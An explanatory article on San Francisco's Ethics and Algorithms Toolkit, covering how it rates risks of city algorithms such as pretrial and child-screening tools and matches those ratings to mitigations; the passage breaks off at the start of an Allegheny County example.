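# Tiered Risk Management for City Algorithms: San Francisco's Ethics and Algorithms Toolkit

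## What is a tiered risk framework, and why did San Francisco help to write one?

A tiered risk framework is a method for rating how much harm a system could do and matching the strictness of its safeguards to that rating. The Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit, which San Francisco and three partners released in September 2018, applies this method to algorithms in city government. It was an early example of such a framework, written for ordinary city staff rather than data scientists.

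An algorithm here is any step-by-step procedure that a government uses to inform or make a decision, from a fixed formula to a machine-learning model, which derives its rules from past data. The procedure need not run on a computer. In some courts and human services agencies, it can be a sheet of paper with steps for an official to follow, as Moore notes in *Algorithmic Transparency and Vendor Accountability*, a draft review for the US Agency for Global Media.

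### What city algorithms do

Governments long used algorithms mostly for counting tasks, such as running the payroll or tracking calls to the 311 service line. By 2018 they had begun to use algorithms to deliver services, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Cities are using data to make decisions more than ever* (2018), and some mistakes had come to matter far more than others.

A San Francisco project is at the low end of the risk range. DataSF, the city's data office, worked with the Assessor-Recorder, the department that values property for tax. DataSF's *Ode to Joy* reports that by March 2018 the project had cut a backlog by more than 250 assessments. An error there would mostly mean lost time and revenue. Errors in New York's fire inspections are more serious. The city has about a million properties and few inspectors, so it uses data on past fires and building traits to choose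 which buildings to inspect, and a dangerous building that ranks too low may not be inspected.

Decisions about liberty rank higher still. In 2016, San Francisco Superior Court began to use the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that informs judges' decisions about whom to release before trial. A Texas foundation supplied it free, and the aim was to stop poor people from sitting in jail because they could not pay bail. The Benton Institute's *When the Government Rules by Software, Citizens are Left in the Dark* reports that the court's agreement with the foundation barred it from disclosing information about the tool. A representative of the city's public defender said in an interview for *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) that judges follow its "do not release" recommendations in more than 90 percent of cases. That figure comes from one office and does not show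 how much the tool influences judges, who might have held many of these defendants anyway. But if the figure is roughly right, there is little to stop an error in the formula from keeping someone in jail.

### Risk, severity and tiers

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, usually by multiplying them when both have numbers. Suppose a tool for sorting tax files misplaces 1 file in 20, and each mistake delays the file by a week. The expected harm is 0.05 × 7, or 0.35 days of delay per file. Suppose also that a pretrial formula wrongly keeps 1 defendant in 200 in jail for 30 days. The expected harm is 0.005 × 30, or 0.15 days in jail per defendant. Few people would consider the tax tool worse despite its higher number, because a day in jail is far graver than a day's delay to a file. If a day in jail counts as 100 times as grave, the pretrial formula scores 15 against the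 tax tool's 0.35. The factor of 100 is a value judgment that can't be derived from data.

City staff seldom have figures even this good, so frameworks use a severity scale instead, which is an ordered set of levels such as low, medium and high. Assessors, who answer the questions and assign the ratings, usually apply the scale to several risk categories. Each category covers one kind of possible harm or failure, such as the algorithm's impact on people or bias in its data. Many frameworks then place the algorithm as a whole in a risk tier, which determines the safeguards it must have.

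*Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment* (2023), a review of such frameworks, classifies the toolkit as covering hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In ordinary usage, those words mean a possible source of harm, the people it could affect, and how badly it would hurt them. The review lists another factor, "mitigation risk", for a similar framework from New South Wales but not for the toolkit.

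A mitigation is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. For example, human review can catch an error before it affects anyone, and an appeal can shorten the harm from an error that has already happened. The risk that remains with mitigations in place is called the residual risk, and a city accepts it when it goes ahead with the algorithm.

Tiers are based on proportionality, which means stricter safeguards for higher risk. Safeguards take money and staff time. Requiring an outside audit for every algorithm might mean that a tool for sorting tax files is never worth building, while requiring none would give a pretrial formula no more scrutiny than the tax tool. New Zealand's government gives much the same reason in data.govt.nz's *AIA user guide*, which describes the risk-based approach as a way to let agencies improve services while keeping the public's trust. *Algorithmic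 Fairness*, a paper from Harvard's civic data program, Data-Smart City Solutions, warns that transparency rules can be so onerous that agencies give up on data and go back to conjecture. The weakness of proportionality is that it depends on accurate ratings. If an assessor rates an algorithm too low, it gets light safeguards, which are the least likely to expose the mistake.

### The reporting on criminal risk scores

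Much of the public worry that preceded the toolkit goes back to *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a commercial product that scores defendants on how likely they are to commit new crimes. (Courts call this "risk assessment" too, but it rates a person, while a framework like the toolkit rates an algorithm.) The reporters got hold of the scores of over 7,000 people whom police in Broward County, Florida, had arrested during 2013 or 2014, then looked up which of them faced new charges within two years.

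The software's predictions of reoffending were right 61 percent of the time, and its overall error rate was roughly the same for black and white defendants, but the types of error differed. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labeled 44.9 percent of the black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5 percent of the white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had labeled 47.7 percent of the white defendants as lower risk, compared with 28 percent of the black ones. After adjusting for criminal history, age and gender, ProPublica still found black defendants 45 percent more likely to get a score predicting a future crime of some kind. None of the 137 questions behind the scores was about race. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected the analysis and defended the accuracy of its test, but would not publish its calculations.

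The numbers matter to anyone designing a risk rating because a single accuracy figure would have hidden the problem. The case of Paul Zilly, a Wisconsin man convicted of stealing a lawnmower and some tools, matters to them too. The prosecution and defense had agreed on a year in county jail, but the judge saw Zilly's scores, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. Tim Brennan, who had created the software, then testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge cut the term to 18 months, saying he would probably have imposed that sentence without the score.

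Later research cast doubt on returning to human judgment as a remedy. Two Dartmouth researchers, whose study Data-Smart City Solutions summarizes, compared COMPAS with volunteers recruited online who had no training in criminal justice. Using data on 1,000 of the Broward defendants, they found that the software was 65 percent accurate and the volunteers 67 percent, with the same degree of bias in both. A formula that used only age and number of prior convictions matched COMPAS. These results reflect poorly on COMPAS, but they don't support relying on unaided human judgment either. The Harvard paper concluded that cities should improve their algorithms rather than abandon them, and the toolkit starts from the same position.

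### How the toolkit came about

Andrew Nicklin, one of the toolkit's authors, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the ProPublica story spurred him to work on it. Nicklin was director of data practices at Johns Hopkins University's Center for Government Excellence (GovEx). San Francisco had begun its work separately. DataSF credits an intern, Charlie Moffett, with the foundation research in the summer of 2017, and the toolkit's introduction mentions a DataSF research paper among the policy papers that preceded it. Government Technology's *Anti-Bias Toolkit Offers Government a Closer Look at Automated Decision-Making* traces the idea to conversations between GovEx and DataSF. The city probably also had a practical motive, since DataSF had launched a data science service for city departments in 2017 and was now producing its own algorithms.

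According to McKinney (2019), *Our Algorithms are Biased*, a small workshop in San Francisco in February 2018 turned the talk into a project. Miriam McKinney was a data analyst at GovEx and another of the five authors. The others were Joy Bonaguro, San Francisco's first chief data officer, who had left the post by the release; Dave Anderson, an advisory board member at Data Community DC, a Washington group; and Jane Wiseman, a senior fellow at Harvard's Ash Center. Harvard's part in the partnership appears under two names, Data-Smart and the Civic Analytics Network, which is a collaborative of city data officials based at the university. The draft began as what McKinney calls a "lengthy, clunky, formal document" and ended as a shorter, color-coded one.

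The team presented a beta version at the Data for Good Exchange. Bloomberg's *D4GX 2018 Keynote* (2018) says the conference took place at the company's New York headquarters on September 16, 2018. GovEx released the toolkit the next day, according to Route Fifty's *Making Algorithms Less Biased* (2018).

Others were responding to the same worry around then. New York had convened a task force in May to recommend how the city should assess its automated decisions, Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a review board for open data, and researchers at the University of Chicago had released software for auditing data for bias. The toolkit's creators still saw a need for something practitioners could use. Nicklin said in Route Fifty's *Is that algorithm safe to use?* (2018) that government employees had no process for judging how risky their algorithms were or for managing the risk.

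### Why risk management, and on what assumptions

The authors chose risk management because governments were already familiar with it. According to their introduction, which beSpacific's *Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit* reproduces, they also chose it because the toolkit can recommend specific mitigations once staff have identified and quantified levels of risk. A list of ethical principles does not connect a department's concerns to specific tasks in this way.

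Treating ethics as risk management also narrows the subject. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a study of how AI ethics toolkits describe their own work, cites this one as an example of the approach and notes that not all toolkits treat ethics as avoiding bad outcomes. People who rate a project's risks tend to take its purpose as given and look for what could go wrong along the way.

The introduction sets three goals: to elicit conversation, to encourage teams to evaluate risk together, and to get them to plan mitigations before problems occur. All three concern what staff do, and none includes a promise of less harm to residents. GovEx's press release, as quoted by MeriTalk, was bolder, giving the main goal as ensuring that automated decisions are fair and that unintentional harm is minimal. Nicklin's description to Government Technology, "a place to start a conversation", is more believable,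 since a questionnaire cannot ensure fairness.

The authors also stated five assumptions, one of which is that government use of algorithms is inevitable. That is hard to dispute as a general trend, but it does not hold for every project. Philadelphia's police tested a program that suggested where to put patrol vehicles, saw no results, and judged that such tools added nothing to their own analysts' work. Nicklin also told Route Fifty that with some projects a city "may want to consider not doing it."

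Another assumption is that people usually collect data separately from analyzing and using it, and for different purposes. For example, an arrest record documents police work, but a predictive model uses it as evidence about who will commit crimes.

The remaining three are that all data, all algorithms and all people have bias. McKinney presents them as a deduction, in which biased people and biased data lead to biased algorithms. The logic is loose, since biased people can write a sound payroll formula, but the assumptions are useful as a working rule. Nobody likes to admit that their data might be biased, and the team at first doubted whether to use the word, one member recalls in BRINK's *Algorithms Are Fraught with Bias. Is There a Fix?*. If staff take bias as a given, they can skip the argument over whether they have any and discuss what kind and how much.

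For that discussion, the team distinguished two kinds of bias. Technical bias comes from inaccurate or unrepresentative data, while historic bias comes from past discrimination, unfair policy or social inequality. Marijuana arrests show why the two need separate attention. Data-Smart City Solutions reports that police are more than three times as likely to arrest black people as white people for possession, though both groups use drugs at about the same rate. Even if a database recorded all those arrests correctly, a model trained on it could make wrong predictions about who uses marijuana.

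BRINK reports that the authors also argued over harder questions: whether old data counts as historically biased, whether a broad benefit outweighs harm to an individual, whether it is unethical to use an algorithm that no one can interpret, and whether intended and unintended outcomes should count equally. Anyone who writes a questionnaire with fixed levels has to answer such questions, at least implicitly, before assessors use it.

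### The parts of the toolkit

The toolkit consists of five documents. An overview defines terms, explains the main types of machine learning and outlines situations in which a city might use the toolkit. Part 1 takes assessors through six steps to characterize an algorithm and its risks, and they use a separate worksheet to track their answers and combine them into overall risk values. Part 2 sets out mitigations, which assessors choose based on their findings in Part 1. One optional appendix has more detailed questions about a department's data, and the other explains how easily bias arises.

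Bonaguro said in a statement at the release that practitioners could use all this immediately, "without complicated policy or overhead," but the work looks heavier than that. Moore, describing the documents, warns assessors not to expect to finish Part 1 in a few hours and says they will almost certainly need help from data analysts, technology staff, stakeholders or the vendor. Some of the mitigations in Part 2 are burdensome enough to need executive and political support. The authors had non-specialists in mind, but according to the toolkit's entry in the catalog of OECD OPSI (2018), the OECD's public-sector innovation observatory, they assume users understand their data and know the basics of algorithms.

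## How does the toolkit score an algorithm?

Part 1 is a questionnaire. For each kind of risk, a team answers questions about the algorithm and uses the answers to rate how serious the risk is.

Moore counts six steps in Part 1, while Route Fifty reports that GovEx collapsed the risk factors into seven categories. These are probably counts of different things, since Moore's steps characterize the algorithm as well as its risks, and a single step could produce two ratings. The questions that the authors and reporters describe fall under five headings: impact, data use, accountability, historic bias and technical bias.

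The risk levels are clearest for historical data, the past records that an algorithm learns from or uses to make decisions. According to Route Fifty, the toolkit describes what low-, medium- and high-risk historical data look like. For accountability, Nicklin explained which features make an algorithm riskier, but not where one level ends and the next begins. For impact and data use, reporters recorded the questions but not the cut-offs between levels.

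### Impact

According to Route Fifty's summary of the toolkit's advice, officials should work out how many people an algorithm will affect before using it. That question can have several reasonable answers.

Some local governments brought to the toolkit's debut an algorithm for judging whether a child is at risk of abuse or neglect. If one scored 10,000 children, of whom 100 were in real danger, it might flag 80 of those 100 along with 500 children who were safe. An assessor could then count the people affected as 10,000 (everyone it scored), 580 (everyone it flagged), 520 (everyone it got wrong) or 20 (the children in danger it missed). On a hypothetical scale with cut-offs at 100 and 1,000 people, the same algorithm could rate low, medium or high, depending on which count the assessor used.

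Severity is no easier to score, because the two kinds of error hurt different people. A child the tool misses may be badly injured, while a family it wrongly flags faces a frightening investigation that at worst could separate a child from its parents. Chicago uses data to identify the children most at risk of lead poisoning, as The Philadelphia Inquirer describes, and a false alarm there probably leads only to a home inspection or a blood test. Both tools rank children by risk and might score the same number of them, but a wrong flag from the first tool does much more damage.

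The authors argued about cases like this in general terms. One dispute, as a team member put it in BRINK, was "whether global benefit outweighs the impact of individual harm." Suppose that caseworkers without the tool would find 60 of the 100 endangered children and wrongly investigate 400 families. The tool then finds 20 more children but leads to 100 more needless investigations. An assessor who weighs the benefit against the harm could call this a good trade and rate the impact low, while another would note that 500 blameless families will be under investigation and rate it high.

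The BRINK article does not say how the argument ended, but for a risk rating, the second assessor has the better case. The rating is meant to determine how much protection people need, and those 500 families need the same protection however many children the tool saves. The benefit belongs in the separate decision about whether to run the program. The drawback of this approach is that a useful tool can look worse than the practice it replaces, because nobody fills in a worksheet for the caseworkers' own judgment.

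The team also disagreed about whether intended and unintended outcomes should carry the same weight. Techwire gives the example of a teacher who has always done well in evaluations but suddenly scores lower on an automated one. If the school district withholds raises from low scorers, this teacher loses money even though the district meant that to happen only to weak teachers. The loss is the same size as a weak teacher's, which is a reason to give both outcomes the same severity.

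The intended and unintended outcomes differ in likelihood, because the district knows that the first will happen and has to guess at the second. Any risk calculation already combines likelihood with severity, so an assessor who also lowers the severity score of a harm because it is unintended discounts it twice. The BRINK article advises governments to assume that a harmful outcome is coming and prepare for it, which suggests taking unintended harm seriously.

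Assessors can also go wrong by rating the risk to the department instead of the risk to the people affected. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* contrasts the language of harm in ethics toolkits, which centers on the people affected and often acknowledges what particular groups have already suffered, with the language of risk, which is about what might go wrong for the organization. A city that investigates 500 poor families without cause may hear few complaints, while a billing error in a wealthy district could fill a council meeting. If staff read "impact" as trouble for the department, they will wrongly rate the billing error higher.

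### Data use

To assess data use, the Ethics and Algorithms Toolkit assumes that people usually collect data for one purpose and analyze it for another. Assessors look at how and when the data was collected and compare its original purpose with the new one. Part of the concern is statistical. Researchers told The Philadelphia Inquirer that data that serves one purpose well may distort the results when a city uses it for another, and that having more data does not necessarily help.

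For example, records of 311 calls are a sound basis for sending out repair crews, because each call reports a problem that someone wants fixed. But if the city uses the same records to rank neighborhoods by the condition of their streets, which the records were never meant to measure, the ranking will partly reflect how likely residents are to call.

The mismatch is harder to see in New York's use of taxi trip data to decide how to regulate its taxi fleet. The records are about taxis and the city uses them to govern taxis, so an assessor might well rate the risk low. But a trip is recorded only if a passenger finds a taxi. Suppose that 100 people look for a taxi in each of two districts on the same evening, and 90 find one in the first but only 30 in the second. A regulator who treats trips as a measure of demand would conclude that the second district needs a third as many taxis as the first,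 when it actually has the shortage.

The same records would be good for studying fares or travel times. A data-use rating depends on both the data and its purpose, so a department can't rate a dataset once and reuse the rating for every project. The date of the data matters for a similar reason. Even carefully kept trip records from before ride-hailing apps describe a market that no longer exists.

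A statistically sound use of data can also be one that people never agreed to. Passengers who accept that the city counts taxi trips may not expect it to work out where they go at night. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists privacy and security among the principles that the toolkit covers, so the toolkit evidently addresses this concern too. Statistical soundness and consent need separate thought, because improving one can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. More detailed trip records might improve an estimate of demand, but they would also reveal more about each passenger.

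### Accountability

The accountability questions cover who or what makes the decision and how, whether anyone can explain it, and whether there is a review process. Route Fifty gives the fullest account of what raises the rating. An algorithm that acts on its own is much riskier than one that only presents information. One that recommends a decision to an official presumably falls somewhere between. An algorithm that involves no machine learning is easier to explain than a complex model whose designers don't fully understand its implications. An algorithm is also riskier if the city can't access its code, because an auditor may need to change the algorithm or recreate the conditions that led to a result.

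Auditing an algorithm across many cases can reveal faults that don't show up in an explanation of why it treated one person as it did. ProPublica found the unequal error rates in COMPAS by comparing thousands of scores with later arrests, and even a clear explanation of any one defendant's score would not have revealed them.

Access to an algorithm's code is separate from whether people can understand how it works. A company can keep a simple formula secret, but a city can negotiate contract terms on access before it buys. If nobody understands a model even after the city publishes all of its code, the problem comes from the choice of model. An assessor who treats both cases as "black boxes" will miss that they have different causes.

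The authors disagreed about whether it is unethical to use an algorithm that is difficult or impossible to interpret. One argument that it is unethical is that a resident who has lost a benefit or been held in jail can hardly contest the decision if no one can state the reason for it. Nicklin told Route Fifty, more mildly, that governments will "sometimes" have to give the reason for an algorithm's decision. That position allows for tools whose results people can check directly. For instance, some cities use mapping data to tell first responders the fastest way to an emergency. A dispatcher can compare the predicted times with the actual ones, so there is little need to know how the software chose a street. It therefore makes sense for poor interpretability to raise an algorithm's rating without automatically ruling the algorithm out, provided the rating rises steeply where people have to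 be given reasons.

The usual claim that uninterpretable models are more accurate needs checking in each case. Data-Smart City Solutions describes a formula that matched COMPAS using only age and prior convictions, and it is simple enough for a defendant to follow without help. That was one test of one tool, so it does not show that simple models always do as well. But a department could reasonably ask a vendor to beat a two-line formula before accepting a product it can't explain.

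San Francisco's pretrial formula, the Public Safety Assessment, shows how hard the category can be to rate. On paper, a judge makes the decision and the formula only informs it, which points to a lower rating. But if judges mostly defer to the formula, it is effectively making the decision. Judges reportedly agree with it at a high rate, but they might have made the same decisions without it, and an assessor working from a questionnaire has no better evidence. To find out, the court would have to ask some judges to record a decision before they saw the recommendation, then compare.

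The other answers also support different ratings. The public defender's representative interviewed for *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* said that defense lawyers in San Francisco can see the recommendations, but how fully anyone explains them to defendants probably varies from case to case. The court's nondisclosure agreement counts against the formula on outside scrutiny. A team could defend a low or a high rating, depending on which of these facts it thought most important.

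Residents may not be able to use a review process even where one exists. A department might review an algorithm's performance every year without ever hearing from the people it affects. Xia and colleagues looked for "contestability", a person's ability to challenge a decision and seek redress, and found it in only 5 of 16 frameworks, not including the toolkit. Their coding needs some caution, since they also record the toolkit as having no mitigations, which is plainly wrong given Part 2. Still, the accountability questions that Route Fifty describes are mostly about what the government can know and check. The pretrial study used a different questionnaire, Ethical OS, which includes a direct question on whether people who feel unfairly assessed have any recourse.

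### Why bias has two ratings

The authors split bias into more than one category to make readers stop and think about the history behind their data, according to the team member writing in BRINK. The team member doubted that readers would discuss that history if the toolkit presented bias any other way.

This is a fairly good reason, based on how people fill in forms. City analysts know how to look for blank fields, duplicate entries and typing errors. If the form had a single box marked "bias", they would probably run those checks, find the data clean and write "low". A separate rating for historic bias makes them consider whether a clean, complete record might still result from unfair treatment.

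Technical and historic bias can overlap. Suppose that immigrants avoid a city clinic because officials there once reported patients to the immigration authorities. The clinic's data now underrepresent immigrants, which is technical bias, but the cause is past policy, which makes it historic bias too. A team could enter the problem under either heading or both. Entering it twice might inflate the overall result, but that is a smaller danger than leaving it out entirely because it seemed to belong under the other heading each time.

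### Historic bias

For example, Nicklin told Route Fifty that an algorithm could be at "high risk of historical bias" if it uses an old dataset that has been through several cultural and organizational changes. The team also disagreed about whether to define older data as historically biased.

Age is a useful warning sign, because old records reflect the laws and habits of their time, and the staff who knew how they were made have often left. But it works badly as a definition. Last month's arrest reports can reflect a good deal of discrimination, which is absent from forty-year-old rainfall measurements, even if those are out of date. New data can also reflect old decisions. An accurate, current list of home addresses still reflects where banks and landlords once allowed people to live. Nicklin's wording refers partly to the data's history, which is a better guide than the date alone.

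The two-fact formula that matched COMPAS is a good test of the toolkit because it looks harmless and could still reflect bias in policing. It is short, contains nothing about race, and would do very well on explainability. But one of its two inputs is prior convictions, and a conviction usually begins with a police officer's decision about where to look.

Suppose two neighborhoods have 1,000 residents each, and 100 people in each commit the same minor offense every year. Police patrol the first more heavily and catch 30 offenders there, compared with 10 in the second. A model trained on these records will estimate the risk at 3 percent in the first neighborhood and 1 percent in the second, though the true figure is 10 percent in both. If the city tests the model against the next year's arrests and the patrols have not changed, the predictions will appear exactly right. The usual accuracy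 test can't reveal the error because the same patrols distorted both the training data and the test data.

The BRINK article argues that unless a government knows how many crimes people actually commit, including those the police never hear of, adjusting the data or the algorithm toward a preferred result only distorts the prediction further. On this view, there is no basis for predicting incidents that the data don't fairly represent. Taken literally, that would rule out a good deal of predictive policing, so a rating of "high" would be too weak a response.

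But the same article quotes Sandra Mayson, a law professor at the University of Georgia, who writes that giving up algorithms for judges' own assessments is "to discard the precise mirror for the cloudy one." A judge who reads a defendant's record sees the same convictions and weighs them in a way that nobody can inspect.

Both positions can be right, but about different kinds of prediction. Courts record a missed hearing no matter who misses it, so missed hearings are a fairly sound outcome to train a model on, even though people may miss them for reasons such as lack of transport. Records of minor drug offenses depend heavily on where the police were. An assessor rating historic bias therefore has to examine both the model's inputs and the outcome it is trained to predict, which in criminal justice is often the more biased of the two.

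### Technical bias

A competent analyst will notice some kinds of technical bias, such as a file in which a tenth of the addresses are wrong, or a citywide model trained on records from one district. The BRINK article raises a subtler possibility, that an algorithm may perform badly because the conditions it is used in differ from those its designers assumed. Data that is accurate and representative of one place can still be a poor guide to another.

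New York tried the toolkit on the automation behind its teacher evaluations, and in evaluations of this kind it is hard to say what counts as bias. Suppose a district rates teachers by how much their students' test scores rise in a year. Students' gains vary for many reasons, say with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 points. The average gain for a class of 25 will then vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10/√25, or 2 points.

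Among 1,000 equally good teachers, about 23 will score more than 4 points below their true level in any year through luck alone. The next year, it will mostly be different teachers. Luck may explain a case like the one in Techwire's example, where a teacher with a good record suddenly scored poorly.

Statisticians would call this noise rather than bias, because it pushes scores up as often as down and favors no group. A team that checks for bias by comparing average scores for men and women, or for black and white teachers, will not detect it. But the toolkit's technical category covers accuracy as well as representativeness, and a score that can fall 4 points by chance does not accurately measure one teacher in one year. The noise should therefore raise the rating, by an amount that depends on how the scores are used. When scores are averaged over three years, the chance error shrinks enough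 that fewer than one teacher in 1,000 would fall that far below, and it matters even less if a district looks only at the average for a whole school.

The same data can also be unrepresentative. If struggling students are more likely to miss the test, a teacher with many absent students will look better than one whose students all took it. That bias runs in one direction, so more years of data would not remove it.

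### From answers to ratings

The team wanted what McKinney calls a "risk scoring tool", complex enough to deal with advanced data science but simple enough not to overwhelm the reader. To help meet both goals, the team used a color-coded format and a worksheet, which gives assessors one place to keep their answers as they move between categories.

Assessors using the toolkit examine the details of the system, consult others where necessary and decide the ratings themselves. Xia and colleagues contrast frameworks of this type with the Canadian government's online tool, which calculates scores automatically from the options a user selects. Scoring by hand helps in cases like the pretrial formula, where a team can write down that a judge formally decides but rarely departs from the recommendation. An automatic calculator could take this into account only if it already had an option for it.

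The disadvantage is that the result depends on who does the rating. Xia and colleagues warn that frameworks built on questions and checklists rely mainly on subjective evaluation, which assessors' beliefs and experience can bias. The toolkit itself starts from the assumption that all people have bias. A fire inspector and a housing lawyer might read the same description of medium-risk data and rate the same records differently.

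Timing affects the ratings too. The advice is to assess an algorithm before using it, but Xia and colleagues found that the toolkit does not specify which stages of a system's life it covers. The stage can change the answers to several of the questions. At the planning stage, a team rating the child-screening tool would have to guess how many safe families it will flag. After six months of use, the team could count them, and the impact rating might change even if the algorithm stayed the same.

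Teams are meant to do this work together, partly so that such differences come out in conversation. A group can also catch things that one person would miss, since a caseworker, for example, may know how colleagues actually use a score. But *Seeing Like a Toolkit* points out that people may feel pressure to stay silent when the rest of their team agrees, and that toolkits calling for group discussion offer little help with the politics of convening one. The group may include the analyst who built the model and the manager who promised it to the mayor. If the manager speaks first and says "medium", the team will probably write "medium" on the worksheet. Asking everyone to write down a rating before anyone speaks would at least show whether the others agreed with the manager.

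## How does a risk level lead to a particular mitigation?

After finishing the worksheet, a team uses Part 2 of the toolkit, "Manage Algorithm Risk", to find measures that address the risks it rated in Part 1. Moore describes the results as highly customized, so two departments can get quite different lists of measures.

### What Part 2 recommends

Descriptions of the toolkit list four possible responses to a risk: community engagement, performance monitoring, a review board, and dropping the project. They don't fully specify which risk level in which category calls for which response. Route Fifty reports only that a project might need a monitoring program or a "large-scale review board" depending on the situation. Still, the strengths and limits of each response give a fair idea of which risks it suits.

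Performance monitoring means comparing an algorithm's predictions with what later happens, for as long as the city uses it. For example, a tool might predict which buildings will fail a fire inspection. If 30 of every 100 buildings it flagged failed in the first year but only 18 of every 100 in the third, the tool may be out of date, and the city can retrain or retire it. An analyst could check this in a few hours a month, using records the fire department already keeps.

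Monitoring is therefore a way to address technical bias that takes few resources, but it reveals bias only through mistakes that have already happened. A city can accept some wasted inspections as a result, but not people spending weeks in jail by mistake.

A review board can step in earlier because people from outside the project examine it before launch. If the department needs their approval, they can insist on changes. A board can also address questions that monitoring can't settle, such as whether a city should use drug treatment records to predict anything at all. But a board needs members, meetings, staff support and someone willing to give it authority, and that is a lot to set up for a tool that sorts tax files.

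The toolkit's "Mitigation 1" is community engagement. The toolkit text quoted in *Seeing Like a Toolkit* describes good engagement as "people-centered, partnerships-driven, and power-aware." Engagement should use existing social networks, digital tools and physical meeting places, and the community should take part on equal terms. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* criticizes this guidance for giving staff no way to become aware of power or account for it, and for not saying who should do the work. The criticism is fair, because a department could hold one evening meeting in city hall and reasonably claim to have followed the advice.

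Later guidance is more practical. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), which the research organization Data & Society made with the GovAI Coalition, guides government staff who want community input before they adopt an AI system. It shows them how to identify the groups with a stake in the system and plan how to engage them. One purpose is to uncover false assumptions in the design, so engagement can reveal risks as well as reduce them. A team using San Francisco's toolkit that leaves engagement until Part 2 may have to go back and change its answers in Part 1.

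The level of risk can also determine how extensively a city should apply a mitigation. Moore's review includes advice from the consulting firm Deloitte on software that a vendor will not open to inspection. Deloitte suggests writing expectations about AI into vendor contracts and regularly testing a sample of vendors' systems, giving priority to the riskier ones. To decide how often people should review automated decisions, it suggests a spectrum of controls for different uses of AI. Under that approach, a department might have staff check every decision to stop a benefit but only 1 in 50 decisions about which pothole to fill first.

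### Why the toolkit keeps the ratings separate

The toolkit does not add everything up into one score. A single score would hide the information that Part 2 depends on, although it would be easier to report to a mayor and would let a city rank all its algorithms on one list.

Suppose a city rates the risk of an algorithm in five categories (impact, data use, accountability, historic bias and technical bias), scoring low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and then adds up the scores. It has two tools for choosing which homes to inspect for lead paint, both rated medium for impact. One is a vendor's secret model, trained on sound blood-test results. It is high risk for accountability and low risk in the other three categories, for a total of 8. The other is a checklist that anyone can read, based on complaints from years when officials ignored callers from certain neighborhoods. It is high risk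 for historic bias and low risk in the other three categories, also for a total of 8.

The vendor's model needs contract terms that let the city see the code. The checklist needs better data, and those terms would do nothing for it because it is already public. A total of 8 doesn't show which remedy is needed, because 30 of the 243 possible combinations of three levels in five categories add up to 8.

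The wrong mitigation can also make a risk seem controlled when it isn't. Monitoring might work well for the vendor's model, because blood tests show whether the children in a flagged home have been exposed to lead. But monitoring the checklist by counting new complaints would have the same problem as testing a crime model against new arrests, since residents who learned years ago that nobody would come may still not call.

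Separate ratings have their own drawback because the risks interact. A team that looked up each rating by itself could require many safeguards for a street sweeper routing tool because it scored high on accountability risk, even though its mistakes do little harm. It makes more sense for the risk category to determine the kind of measure and the impact rating to determine how much of it to require.

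A measure that reduces one risk can increase another. To find out whether a tool treats racial groups differently, a city needs to know the race of the people the tool scores, and collecting that information raises the data-use risk. Removing a biased input may reduce historic bias but make predictions less accurate. The team should therefore rate the algorithm again after choosing its measures.

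### Who has the power to carry out a measure?

According to Moore, the most burdensome measures in Part 2, which need executive and political support, belong in large-scale programs such as those that support the social safety net.

A practical reason for this is that the analyst who fills in the worksheet can set up a monitoring report but usually can't create an appeals process, reopen a vendor's contract or hire more staff to review decisions. An appeals process might need hearing officers, a budget and perhaps a change in the law. A large benefits program may already have these and can send disputes about an algorithm to its existing hearing officers, but a small office would have to build the process from nothing for one tool.

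*Seeing Like a Toolkit* found the same gap across the 27 toolkits it examined. Most seem written for individual data scientists or technical teams with the power to change a design, and they give little attention to the managers and budgets that limit that power. The study recommends that toolkits help staff make the case to their leaders for more time and resources. The San Francisco toolkit does warn staff that they will need such support, but something like a one-page brief telling a department head what the city must pay for after a high rating would be more useful.

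Moore argues that adding controls to a system after launch typically costs far more than designing them in. Two years after a city signs a contract, when its staff depend on the product, the vendor can charge for access to the code or refuse it.

The team should not count a measure as reducing the risk until someone with authority agrees to it. If a worksheet lists "independent audit" against a high rating but the council never funds the audit, the residual risk is unchanged.

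### The option not to proceed

In a few cases, according to Moore, the risks may be too severe to proceed. Nicklin described dropping a project as one possible corrective action, which makes it an option like monitoring or a review board. This helps staff who have doubts, because they can recommend stopping as an ordinary result of the process rather than as opposition to the project.

Neither account gives a threshold at which a city should stop, but estimating the residual risk can still help a team decide. Suppose a fraud detection tool would wrongly suspend benefits for 500 households a year. If caseworkers review each case and catch 60 percent of the errors, 200 wrong suspensions remain. If an appeals process then corrects half of those, 100 households lose money they were entitled to and never get it back.

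That estimate is probably too hopeful. It assumes that appeals catch the errors caseworkers miss at the same rate as any others, but those errors are likely to be the hard ones. If the hearing officer reads the same misleading file, the appeal may correct only a tenth of the remaining errors, which leaves 180. Some households will not appeal at all. Having an explicit number makes it much harder for the city to avoid deciding whether the fraud it stops is worth the harm to 180 families.

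Sometimes no measure addresses the risk. If the data do not record what the city wants to predict, neither a board nor an appeal can supply the missing information. The city can look for other data or give up the prediction.

Comparing a tool with current practice can give a department reason to keep it. Dropping the tool returns the decision to officials, so the department should check how often its staff get such cases wrong before concluding that dropping it is the cautious choice.

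Financial pressure can make it hard for an agency to stop. Moore notes that vendors may oversell a system or offer it at a discount, which an agency short of funds finds hard to turn down. San Francisco's pretrial formula cost the court nothing. A low price does not reduce the risks, and it leaves out the cost of reviewers, audits and appeals, so a free tool with a high risk rating can be expensive to run properly.

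### A worked example: the Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has a hotline for reporting suspected child abuse or neglect. A call screener decides whether to "screen in" each report, which opens an investigation, or close it. State law requires the county to investigate the most serious allegations of abuse, so screeners mostly use their discretion on other reports, many of which allege neglect.

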